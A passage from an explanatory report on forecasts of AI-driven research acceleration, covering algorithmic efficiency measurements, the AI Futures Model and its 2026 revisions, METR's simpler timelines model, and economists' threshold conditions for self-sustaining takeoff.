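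Researchers took a small modern language model, replaced individual components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components had improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes improved it by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate gains. Including other studies' estimates for better data and a few further improvements raised the total to about 76. The estimate of 22,000 is nearly 300 times larger.

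Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied model size. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of accuracy and 29 times at a higher level, which takes more compute. Extrapolating to a typical large training run of 2023 gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage.

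| Source of the gain, at 2023 scale | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The first two gains grow with scale and account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10^16 FLOP, about a millionth of the 2023 level, all the improvements together may give only about a 20-fold gain.

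Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress could slow substantially if compute stops growing. In their extrapolation, a laboratory that stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have gained 4.3 doublings of efficiency from these ideas, compared with 11.7 at 2023 scale. For the same research effort, its r would be little more than a third as high. Estimates of r based on the most advanced models may therefore count gains from larger compute budgets as gains from research.

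That example is too pessimistic when applied to a takeoff, because a company that stopped buying chips today could still do enormous training runs. A new design as good as the transformer would help immediately at that scale. But the company would lose the extra value that its existing algorithms gain as training runs grow.

Finding such designs is the more serious difficulty, because an idea that matters a great deal at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also describes a review of past advances, which found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using models with under 30 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. If their extrapolation is right, a series of small experiments can sometimes show what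 will happen at large scale.

The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude and is sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, which has been little studied. It also stops at 2023, before companies trained models to reason at length. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* found from historical data that changes in how performance scales had contributed negligibly to progress. There is good evidence of dependence on scale for only one major advance, the transformer, and little evidence for later advances.

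### Steps that have to happen in order

Some delays would remain even with extra chips. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the usual growth models wrongly assume that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. A robot factory's productivity would not double in ten minutes, however many engineers joined it, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

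AI research can be hard to parallelize in two ways. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not necessarily shorten any single run. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell calls the tools for dividing and recombining research "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

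At any moment, these tools limit how much research effort a company can use productively. An explosion then depends on how quickly the limit rises as AI improves. At r = 2, steady progress takes a 1.41-fold rise in research effort per doubling of algorithmic efficiency, and full automation supplies a twofold rise. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

- If the limit at least doubles each time, it never gets in the way and progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
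- If it rises by between 1.41 and 2 times, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If it rises by only 1.41 times, growth stays exponential, perhaps at a higher rate than before automation.

Copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. Trammell expects this to raise the limit on numbers a great deal when research is automated, but only once. He also notes that AI could speed up research by becoming more intelligent, which the limit does not rule out. His argument shows that a high r is not enough for an explosion, but he gives no estimate of how fast the limit rises and says hardly anyone has studied it.

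Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar constraint from the time needed to develop each new AI system. His model has a reproduction number much like the k of Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. The effect of an improvement can multiply by at most this number in each development cycle, however much research a company does during the cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year if cycles last six months, or 130-fold if they last one month.

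### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think forecasters have learned most of what they can from theory and company statistics, and would now learn more from experiments. Most directly, they propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each achieves. This would measure how far ingenuity can make up for a lack of compute, which AI 2027 estimated using informal polls. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. They acknowledge that a test at the frontier needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

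Trammell suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed period. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The results would show how large a group can get before additional agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools increase that size.

Researchers have since run a few related experiments. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent repeated a set of research projects on much more powerful chips. The extra compute didn't improve its average score from an automated reviewer, which went from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes this to the agent's poor experiment design. A shortage of chips evidently isn't holding back this kind of agent today, but the result is little evidence of whether it would hold back AI researchers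 good enough to use the chips well.

METR (2026) has begun to compare people and AI agents on NanoGPT, counting the combined cost of labour, AI use and experiments. It estimates very roughly that each further 1 per cent improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. Its proposed measure, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget above which people are better value than AI.

None of this work randomly assigns compute to skilled human researchers. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomised experiments with labour and compute among the evidence they wanted from AI companies. As cheaper substitutes, they suggested varying the amount of AI labour or asking research managers what they would do with more labour or more compute.

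## The AI Futures Model that replaced AI 2027's forecasts

AI 2027 used separate forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder and the progress from there to superintelligence. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both with the AI Futures Model, a single simulation that starts from current AI systems. It treats experiment compute as an input to research, which the old coding forecast did not. It also lets the AI company's compute grow during takeoff, whereas the old takeoff forecast held it fixed.

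### Three stages of automation

The same equations run throughout, but the developers divide the results into three stages because new effects appear at certain milestones.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The stage ends with the automated coder (AC), an AI that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff. If a company had the AC today and dismissed all its coders, its work would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AC is allowed 5 per cent of the company's compute. It is an easier milestone than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which had to work 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

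In the second stage, AI acquires research taste. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which matches the company's best researcher in taste and makes human researchers obsolete. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, if its taste improves quickly, or if automated coding greatly speeds up research.

In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves without human help until they approach the limits of intelligence. The project defines both "TED-AI" and AGI as an AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) comes later. The developers describe the model's link between skill at AI research and these general abilities as very rough.

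### From coding to better software

The model first calculates how much coding gets done. Coding consists of many tasks of varying difficulty, and the share AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The tasks substitute for one another even less easily than in Davidson's model. If AI does half of them at negligible cost, total coding labour rises at most 2.8-fold, compared with eightfold for research in Davidson's model. By default, the curve levels off at 105 per cent, so AI reaches full automation at a finite level of effective compute.

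Coding labour and experiment compute then combine to produce experiments:

X = [αK^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α)L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

X is the rate of experiments, K is experiment compute, L is coding labour, and α is the weight on compute. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 are default values for diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.5, 100 times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much. ρ corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so a fixed supply of compute caps research.

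With α set at one-half for illustration and compute fixed, 100 times as much coding labour produces only 2.9 times as many experiments, while unlimited coding labour would produce almost 90 times as many. The developers are very unsure how high this ceiling is, and their 90 per cent range runs from 2 to about 200 times the present pace.

Research taste sets the value of each experiment, so research effort is R = T × X, where T is average taste. The median researcher at the company has a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand has 3.7. AI replaces every researcher whose taste it exceeds. Average taste therefore rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on AI's judgement. This averaging probably undervalues the few best researchers, who also set the direction for others. One developer said they had meant to change this but did not get to it in time.

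Research effort then improves software through the growth law:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

Raising software efficiency, S, increases effective compute, E. A higher E lets AI do more coding tasks, makes it more efficient at those it can already do, and improves its research taste. These changes all raise research effort in the next time step.

### When better taste is enough

The developers expect improvements in coding to matter less and less after full automation, because experiments use up the available compute. They therefore ask whether progress would speed up if only research taste kept improving. They call this a taste-only singularity.

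With compute and coding fixed, effective compute (E) grows at the same rate as software efficiency (S). AI's taste is proportional to E^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of E. The growth rate of S is R/S^β, so it is proportional to S^(m−β). Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

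Lifland's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. With these values, taste doubles when effective compute rises about 16-fold, but the research effort needed to keep up the pace rises 2.4-fold. The next doubling therefore takes about 20 per cent longer, and there is no singularity.

If m were 0.4 instead, taste would double with every 5.7-fold rise in effective compute. The effort needed to keep up the pace would rise only 1.7-fold, and each doubling would take 14 per cent less time than the last.

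Lifland's β implies a return to research, r, of about 3.2, which would easily be enough for an explosion if research effort rose in proportion to software efficiency. But in this model, doubling software efficiency improves taste by only 19 per cent, so a high r does not guarantee an explosion, as Cunningham and colleagues warned.

The value of m is also the main reason the new model predicts a slower takeoff than AI 2027, which forecast that each doubling of research speed would take roughly 0.7 times as long as the last. The developers estimated m from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. This is better evidence than a guess about human-only research time, but none of it measures research taste itself.

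Taste far beyond the human range is even harder to estimate. A survey of 12 people suggested that, within the human range, each standard deviation of taste adds a similar proportion of value. In the model, a superintelligent AI researcher is about nine standard deviations above the median researcher. Its taste would be about 50 times as good if that pattern continued, but the survey could not show whether it does. The model does include an upper limit on taste, which slows improvement at very high levels.

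### Why the coding date moved by three to five years

The project compared the new model with AI 2027's time-horizon method by running both with Lifland's median parameters to forecast the superhuman coder milestone. The older method gave January 2027 with its superexponential curve and September 2028 with its exponential one, while the new model gave December 2031. The table breaks down the difference of about five years between the superexponential forecast and the new model's.

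| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute becomes an input | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from accounting for diminishing returns, which the original AI 2027 forecast did not do properly. With Lifland's β, permanently doubling research effort eventually makes software about nine times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, but its efficiency then grows no faster than it would have without the doubling.

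The new model also predicts smaller speed-ups from AI on the way to full coding automation. About half of this difference comes from the coding error that titotal's critique helped to uncover. The rest comes from AI 2027's more optimistic method of estimating the speed-ups between the present and the superhuman coder.

The developers say these repairs to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. Several newspapers reported the change in January 2026 as if the authors had abandoned a confident prediction of 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland objected that the articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the beginning of 2035.

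### The simulated takeoff and the authors' adjustments

With Lifland's parameters, 38 per cent of simulations have a taste-only singularity. In 17 per cent, progress accelerates at least as sharply as in AI 2027's takeoff forecast. Takeoff continues in the remaining runs because companies keep adding compute. In the median run, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in five years.

Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo simply accepts the model's output. The table shows how Lifland adjusted it in December 2025.

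| | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile for AC | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of AC to ASI in under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of AC to ASI in under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median time from AC to ASI | 5 years | 2 years |

He moved the coding milestone to a later date because the model probably contains mistakes nobody has found and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. He had made the same kind of adjustment to AI 2027's forecast and thought it had turned out to be right.

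He shortened the takeoff estimate mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These respond more slowly than software, but a year might be enough for them to matter. Once companies have abundant AI labour, they could also move to kinds of research that need less compute. He accepts that unknown errors would probably make takeoff slower, but gives these omissions more weight.

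Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year and a half later. He mostly deferred to the model, keeping its date for the automated coder but widening the range on both sides. His intuition was that full coding automation could not be more than five years away, given how much AI had improved in the previous five.

Kokotajlo trusts the model less about takeoff than about the coding date, and thinks how to model takeoff is a bigger question than the value of any one parameter. For example, early dates go with fast takeoffs in the model, but he suspects that a late start could also bring an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated far more compute by then. He is right that the model's structure matters, since the five-year median depends on assuming that chip research stays at human speed while AI surpasses people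 at everything else.

### METR's criticism and a simpler model

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, Thomas Kwa pointed out that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon needs compared with the previous one. Kwa got the 2049 date with a value of 1, which makes the time horizon curve exponential, while lower values make it superexponential.

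The effect is smaller with some other settings. Kokotajlo found that an exponential curve delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034, when he kept his other parameters the same. But that delay is still about as large as all the corrections to AI 2027's forecast combined, so Kwa's objection is strong.

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa wrote a version with eight, which uses neither time horizons nor a separate measure of research taste:

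dS/dt = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the tasks that remain, so automating half the tasks doubles effective labour and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and compute. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve but never quite reaches 100 per cent.

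Kwa made three assumptions that should delay automation: time horizons have no special upward curve, some tasks always remain for people, and extra output on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another. He made one assumption that should speed it up, setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, which removes the ceiling on research.

The median date for 99 per cent automation was 2032 (the note gives both mid-2032 and the end of 2032). In most runs, research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. A rough calculation that assumes no acceleration gives a date close to the 2032 median. With Kwa's parameters at the midpoints of their ranges, effective compute has to rise about two-million-fold for AI to go from automating 37.5 per cent of research tasks to 99 per cent. At the growth rate he assumed for January 2026, about 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7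 years, until late 2031.

Kwa's date is therefore mostly an extrapolation of current growth. In his simulations, software improves extremely quickly but slightly slower than exponentially, because AI's help goes into offsetting the growing difficulty of research. This progress could still produce very powerful AI in the early 2030s without an intelligence explosion.

The note also claims that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The model can't support a claim that strong, because Kwa built it in about 15 hours, took its ranges from educated guesses and other forecasts, and left out the late improvements in research taste that a superhuman researcher would need.

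One of the AI Futures Model's developers replied that Kwa's model was implausibly confident that 99 per cent automation would happen before 2040. Kwa agreed that his own overall view was more uncertain. He also thought that uplift, the factor by which AI increases how much work people get done, would narrow the forecasts much more than time horizons could. The developer doubted this because there was so little evidence on uplift, but both thought it could plausibly be the better measure by the end of 2026.

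Their exchange illustrates the difficulty. Kwa used the project website's estimate that AI at the start of 2026 was as useful as having 1.6 times as many software engineers, which means 37.5 per cent automation in his model. He assumed that automation had been at most 20 per cent a year earlier. If it continued along the same S-shaped curve at a steady pace, it would reach 99 per cent in late 2031. The developer then said that the website should have given 1.8, a small correction that moves the date to early 2030.

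### The 2026 revisions

Within months, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By April 2026, Kokotajlo had reversed much of the delay he had added to his forecast since AI 2027.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed how it forecasts the arrival of the automated coder. It accepted the substance of Kwa's complaint, saying that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need and that disagreement over the curve could lead to vastly different dates. It added two methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

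The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that engineers at AI companies worked twice as fast with AI (an uplift of 2), that the gain doubled every five months, and that AI could replace all the engineers at an uplift of 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in about May 2028.

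Kokotajlo considered estimates of current uplift ranging from about 1.04 to 4. His evidence pointed to a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. The table shows how many months the gain takes to reach 19 in each case.

| Current uplift | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Gain doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
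| 1.04 | 31 | 44 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 |

These dates all fall between the spring of 2027 and the spring of 2030, a much narrower range than 2028 to 2049. That is an advantage of the method, but it depends on steady exponential growth and on 20 being the right target. In the full model's median case, the target is 32.

The project's revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The project extrapolates this relationship to the revenue it expects a company to have when it automates coding. It admits that revenue also depends on profit margins, the share of compute that serves customers, and other factors besides capabilities.

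The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. They also say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

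Overall, the August forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. It gave him a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60 per cent. The project also said its dates assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing them down.

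### Retraining, taste and AI 2040

The August version made two changes that have opposite effects on takeoff speed. One is that it now simulates the leading model's training run, so a company has to train a system before it benefits from better algorithms. Including this delay, which Forethought had studied separately, makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

The other change concerns research taste, which Lifland expected to improve faster because of an evaluation by P-Zero Research that was still unpublished at the time. According to Halstead, preliminary results showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matching human experts on the evaluation's tasks, which have checkable answers. If that holds for real research, AI may master taste soon after it masters coding.

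The next table applies the authors' August estimates to the condition for a taste-only singularity. It scales Lifland's December value of m in proportion to the changes in the two taste parameters and keeps β at 0.315 for every author.

| | Speed at which AI's taste improves | Best researcher's taste relative to the median | Implied m | Length of each doubling of taste relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
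| Lifland, before the change | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

On these assumptions, Lifland's central case is still just short of a singularity, while Halstead's and Kokotajlo's are past that threshold. The three work on the same model with the same evidence, and their results differ because they disagree modestly about two poorly measured quantities.

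Halstead also adjusted for factors the model omits that could make takeoff faster or slower. He capped the time from automated coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations, to allow for AI speeding up chip research and production. In a quarter of them he set a minimum of six months, because real research has more sequential steps than the model includes.

The AI Futures Project first wrote the training-run simulation for *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by preventing AI-driven research from setting off a rapid takeoff and ensuring that most progress comes from added compute instead of better software. The scenario still assumes that without their intervention, takeoff would be fast and superintelligence would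 arrive in 2030.

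## The 2026 estimate of the feedback loop's strength

The AI Futures Model needs 33 parameters to simulate a whole takeoff. In September 2026, Cunningham and eight other economists asked the narrower question of whether better AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They reduced the answer to three numbers and concluded that the feedback has probably been too weak so far but seems to be getting stronger.

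### Three numbers that must multiply to more than 1

They measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that the AI Futures Project used in its revenue method. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

r × u × c > 1

- r is the return to research.
- u is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one index point.
- c is the number of points AI gains when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72.

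The scale of the index does not affect the product. If Epoch AI assigned twice as many points to the same progress, c would double and u would halve.

Suppose r is 1, c is 6.5, and algorithms become twice as efficient. AI then gains about 4.5 points. Discoveries have also become harder to find, so research effort has to double to keep the growth rate where it was. Progress therefore accelerates only if 4.5 points of capability more than double research effort, which takes about 15 per cent a point. (This is a continuously compounded rate. The ordinary percentage is nearer 17.)

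The economists combine human researchers, AI systems doing research, and experiment compute into a single quantity called research effort. This lets them use the history of human research to predict what AI research will achieve, but it requires assuming that a given amount of effort has the same effect whatever its source.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimated r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that efficiency triples each year. They assumed the same for research effort, because staff numbers at leading companies had grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Equal growth rates give an r of 1.

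The value for c in the 2026 estimate comes from the relationship between AI models' index scores and the logarithm of their training compute. The slope is about 6.5.

They had almost no evidence for u, so they calculated how high it would need to be. With r at 1 and c at 6.5, the threshold is the 15 per cent in the example above. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

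For comparison, they looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent, and Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so the product is about 0.56. To meet the condition, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

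Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high. Staff estimated their own productivity, and the estimate covers only human work, which is just part of what research needs. Making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple the number of experiments if the number of chips stays the same. The comparison also mixes two systems, because the survey appeared in the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

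### How much the answer depends on r

The paper does not test other values of r, but with u still at 9 per cent and c at 6.5, the product would exceed 1 if r were above about 1.8. For r to be that high while research effort still tripled each year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about sevenfold a year instead of threefold.

Cunningham and colleagues list one higher estimate. Anson Ho of Epoch AI put the gain at tenfold a year in 2026, counting improvements at every stage of development, not just the main training run. Another estimate with the same broad coverage is only 3.5-fold, and Gundlach's team found 2.5-fold for training algorithms at the largest scale.

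The table applies the condition to all four estimates. The last column shows the result if the fourfold gain applies only to labour and labour accounts for a third of research effort, roughly salaries' share of the cost of training a model. Quadrupling labour then raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Product if all research effort rose fourfold | Product if only labour did |
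|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.39 |

A high r can therefore reverse the conclusion only if the survey figure is a nearly accurate measure of all research effort. Even with an r of 2.1, effort would have had to rise 3.2-fold over the 16 points.

A tenfold yearly gain is also hard to reconcile with a c of 6.5. Together they imply that better algorithms alone add 15 points a year. Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points, so extra training compute would have contributed almost nothing. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, its average since 2010, c could be at most about 4.2, and the product would be no more than 0.76. But there is little public data on training compute since 2024, and it may have grown more slowly.

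The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Including this increase would raise the estimated growth of research effort and lower the estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues left it out partly because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before the increase.

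### How well the other two numbers are known

Cunningham and colleagues consider c the best measured of the three. Index scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. But these data show the effect of extra compute, and the calibration assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. That assumption may not hold on a fixed stock of chips if many algorithms help mainly in large training runs, as Gundlach's team found.

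An appendix to the paper suggests that companies may have found such algorithms because they were buying more chips every year and had little reason to look for other kinds. AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute might instead search for algorithms suited to smaller runs. This is plausible, but past progress can't show how many of those exist.

The value of u is by far the least certain. The paper suggests estimating it from spending as well as from surveys. Earlier work on the trade-off between training an AI and running it implies that one index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, u is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers.

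Even at 30 per cent, u would reach 15 per cent only if this share were about half of all research spending. Nobody outside the companies knows the share. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI means coding AI took at most 1 per cent of the company's research compute at the beginning of 2026, so by this method u was probably low then. The trade-off estimate is from 2023 and combines two studies of different tasks, so it may not describe current AI researchers well.

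Another weakness of the survey-based 9 per cent is that it is an average over 16 points, but whether progress is accelerating now depends on the most recent ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to have risen, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

If u started at zero in February 2025, rose steadily and averaged 9 per cent, it would have ended at about 17 per cent, just above the threshold. With a twofold gain instead of a fourfold one, it would have ended at about 9 per cent. The conclusion that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining therefore depends heavily on the survey figure being too high, which is likely but not certain.

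### Better algorithms without broader abilities

The calibration uses one index for both how good AI is at improving algorithms and how useful it is in general. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a version that separates "narrow" capability, which helps find better algorithms, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so it could accelerate by itself.

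Broad capability then accelerates only if it keeps benefiting enough from better algorithms. Suppose the feedback raises the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 15 per cent with each doubling of efficiency. If the benefit to broad capability shrinks by 19 per cent with each doubling, broad capability grows about 7 per cent more slowly each time, even though algorithms keep improving faster.

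A shortage of data could cause such a split. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Training AI to improve algorithms may need little data from the outside world, whereas other practical work may need a lot. The economists expect the narrow kind of acceleration to come first. It could bring solutions to old mathematical problems and advances in computational chemistry, while progress remains slow in fields where results are harder to check.

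They do not regard the boundary as fixed. An AI that only optimises benchmarks might discover a method that lets AI learn from very few examples while in use, which could quickly improve its broader abilities. The separation is a useful warning about relying on benchmark scores, but nobody has measured how much improving one kind of ability improves the other.

### Growth spurts

Acceleration can also stall within algorithm research if AI speeds up only some parts of it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two parts. Making one part ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and another tenfold improvement in the same part adds only 9 per cent.

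Some algorithms also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may keep improving.

The economists expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such as making a trained model run faster. New model designs are harder to test. If the early gains come mostly from easy-to-check work, a few years of fast progress would be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

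METR's NanoGPT experiment fits this pattern. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on people kept producing gains. The curve relating AI spending to results comes from a single run on one task. It shows that current agents can exhaust the easy improvements, but it doesn't show how soon better agents would do so.

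This experiment also bears on a feedback loop that the main calibration leaves out. Better algorithms for running AI let the same chips support more AI researchers, who can then improve both training and running. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the main one, so the two together could cross the threshold even if neither does alone. They think the omitted loop is currently weak because extra spending on agents stops helping so soon.

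### Revenue that buys compute and data

The calibration also holds compute fixed, so it leaves out the loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips and data. That loop can run through a single company or through the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues think the company-level loop is obviously operating already and could speed up AI progress before AI has much effect on total economic output.

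They have not yet estimated the full condition, which needs five more elasticities, but a rough calculation suggests that this loop could matter a great deal. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 index points. With c at 6.5, ten times as much training compute also adds 15 points. So each gain in capability has come with about enough extra revenue to pay for the next one. That would put this loop close to the threshold even without any contribution from AI research.

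The real effect is probably smaller. Revenue and capability rose over the same years, but some of the revenue came from customers gradually adopting AI they could have used earlier. Outside investors also fund much of AI companies' spending. Any company that keeps multiplying its compute by ten will run into limits on chips, power or capital. Local opposition can also slow construction. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

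Data may sometimes be easier to buy than chips. Better filtering of the text for the main training run seems to be a one-time gain, but companies can keep buying material for later training. AI might eventually produce much of this material itself, including the exercises it practises on.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general theory behind these economic loops. It treats the economy as an "innovation network", in which research in one sector, such as software, makes research in others more productive. Higher output also funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

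Links between sectors can sustain an acceleration even when neither sector could do so alone. Suppose doubling the technology in one sector makes research there 1.74 times as fast. This is less than double, so the sector cannot sustain an acceleration by itself. If doubling the technology in a second sector also makes research in the first 1.23 times as fast, doubling both makes it 2.14 times as fast. If the same figures apply to research in the second sector, both accelerate.

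When Davidson and colleagues simulate full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of research in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. They assume the automation of software research rather than predict it, so the result is not a forecast for the six years after 2026.

The authors' equations also make the important assumption that AI work can make up for slow progress on tasks that only people can do. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their article in World Commerce Review, explains that if it cannot, adding more AI workers becomes less and less useful and growth tails off. They argue that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They add that when the loops are only just strong enough, the explosion may take many decades to become visible.

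### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev reached nearly the same threshold by asking whether a small improvement in AI grows or fades over successive development cycles. His reproduction number is:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much improved AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements build on one another if R exceeds 1 and otherwise fade.

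If capability in his model means the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, R equals r × u × c, so the 2026 calibration corresponds to a reproduction number of about 0.56. Even with feedback of that strength, a permanent increase in human research effort would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by more than twice as much, in percentage terms, as it would without AI's help.

Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which AI would reach human-level general ability (AGI) in 24 years without feedback. He places AGI halfway to the limit of what current methods can achieve, and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way. The table adds the highest value R reaches in each case, calculated from his formula.

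| Potential feedback (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

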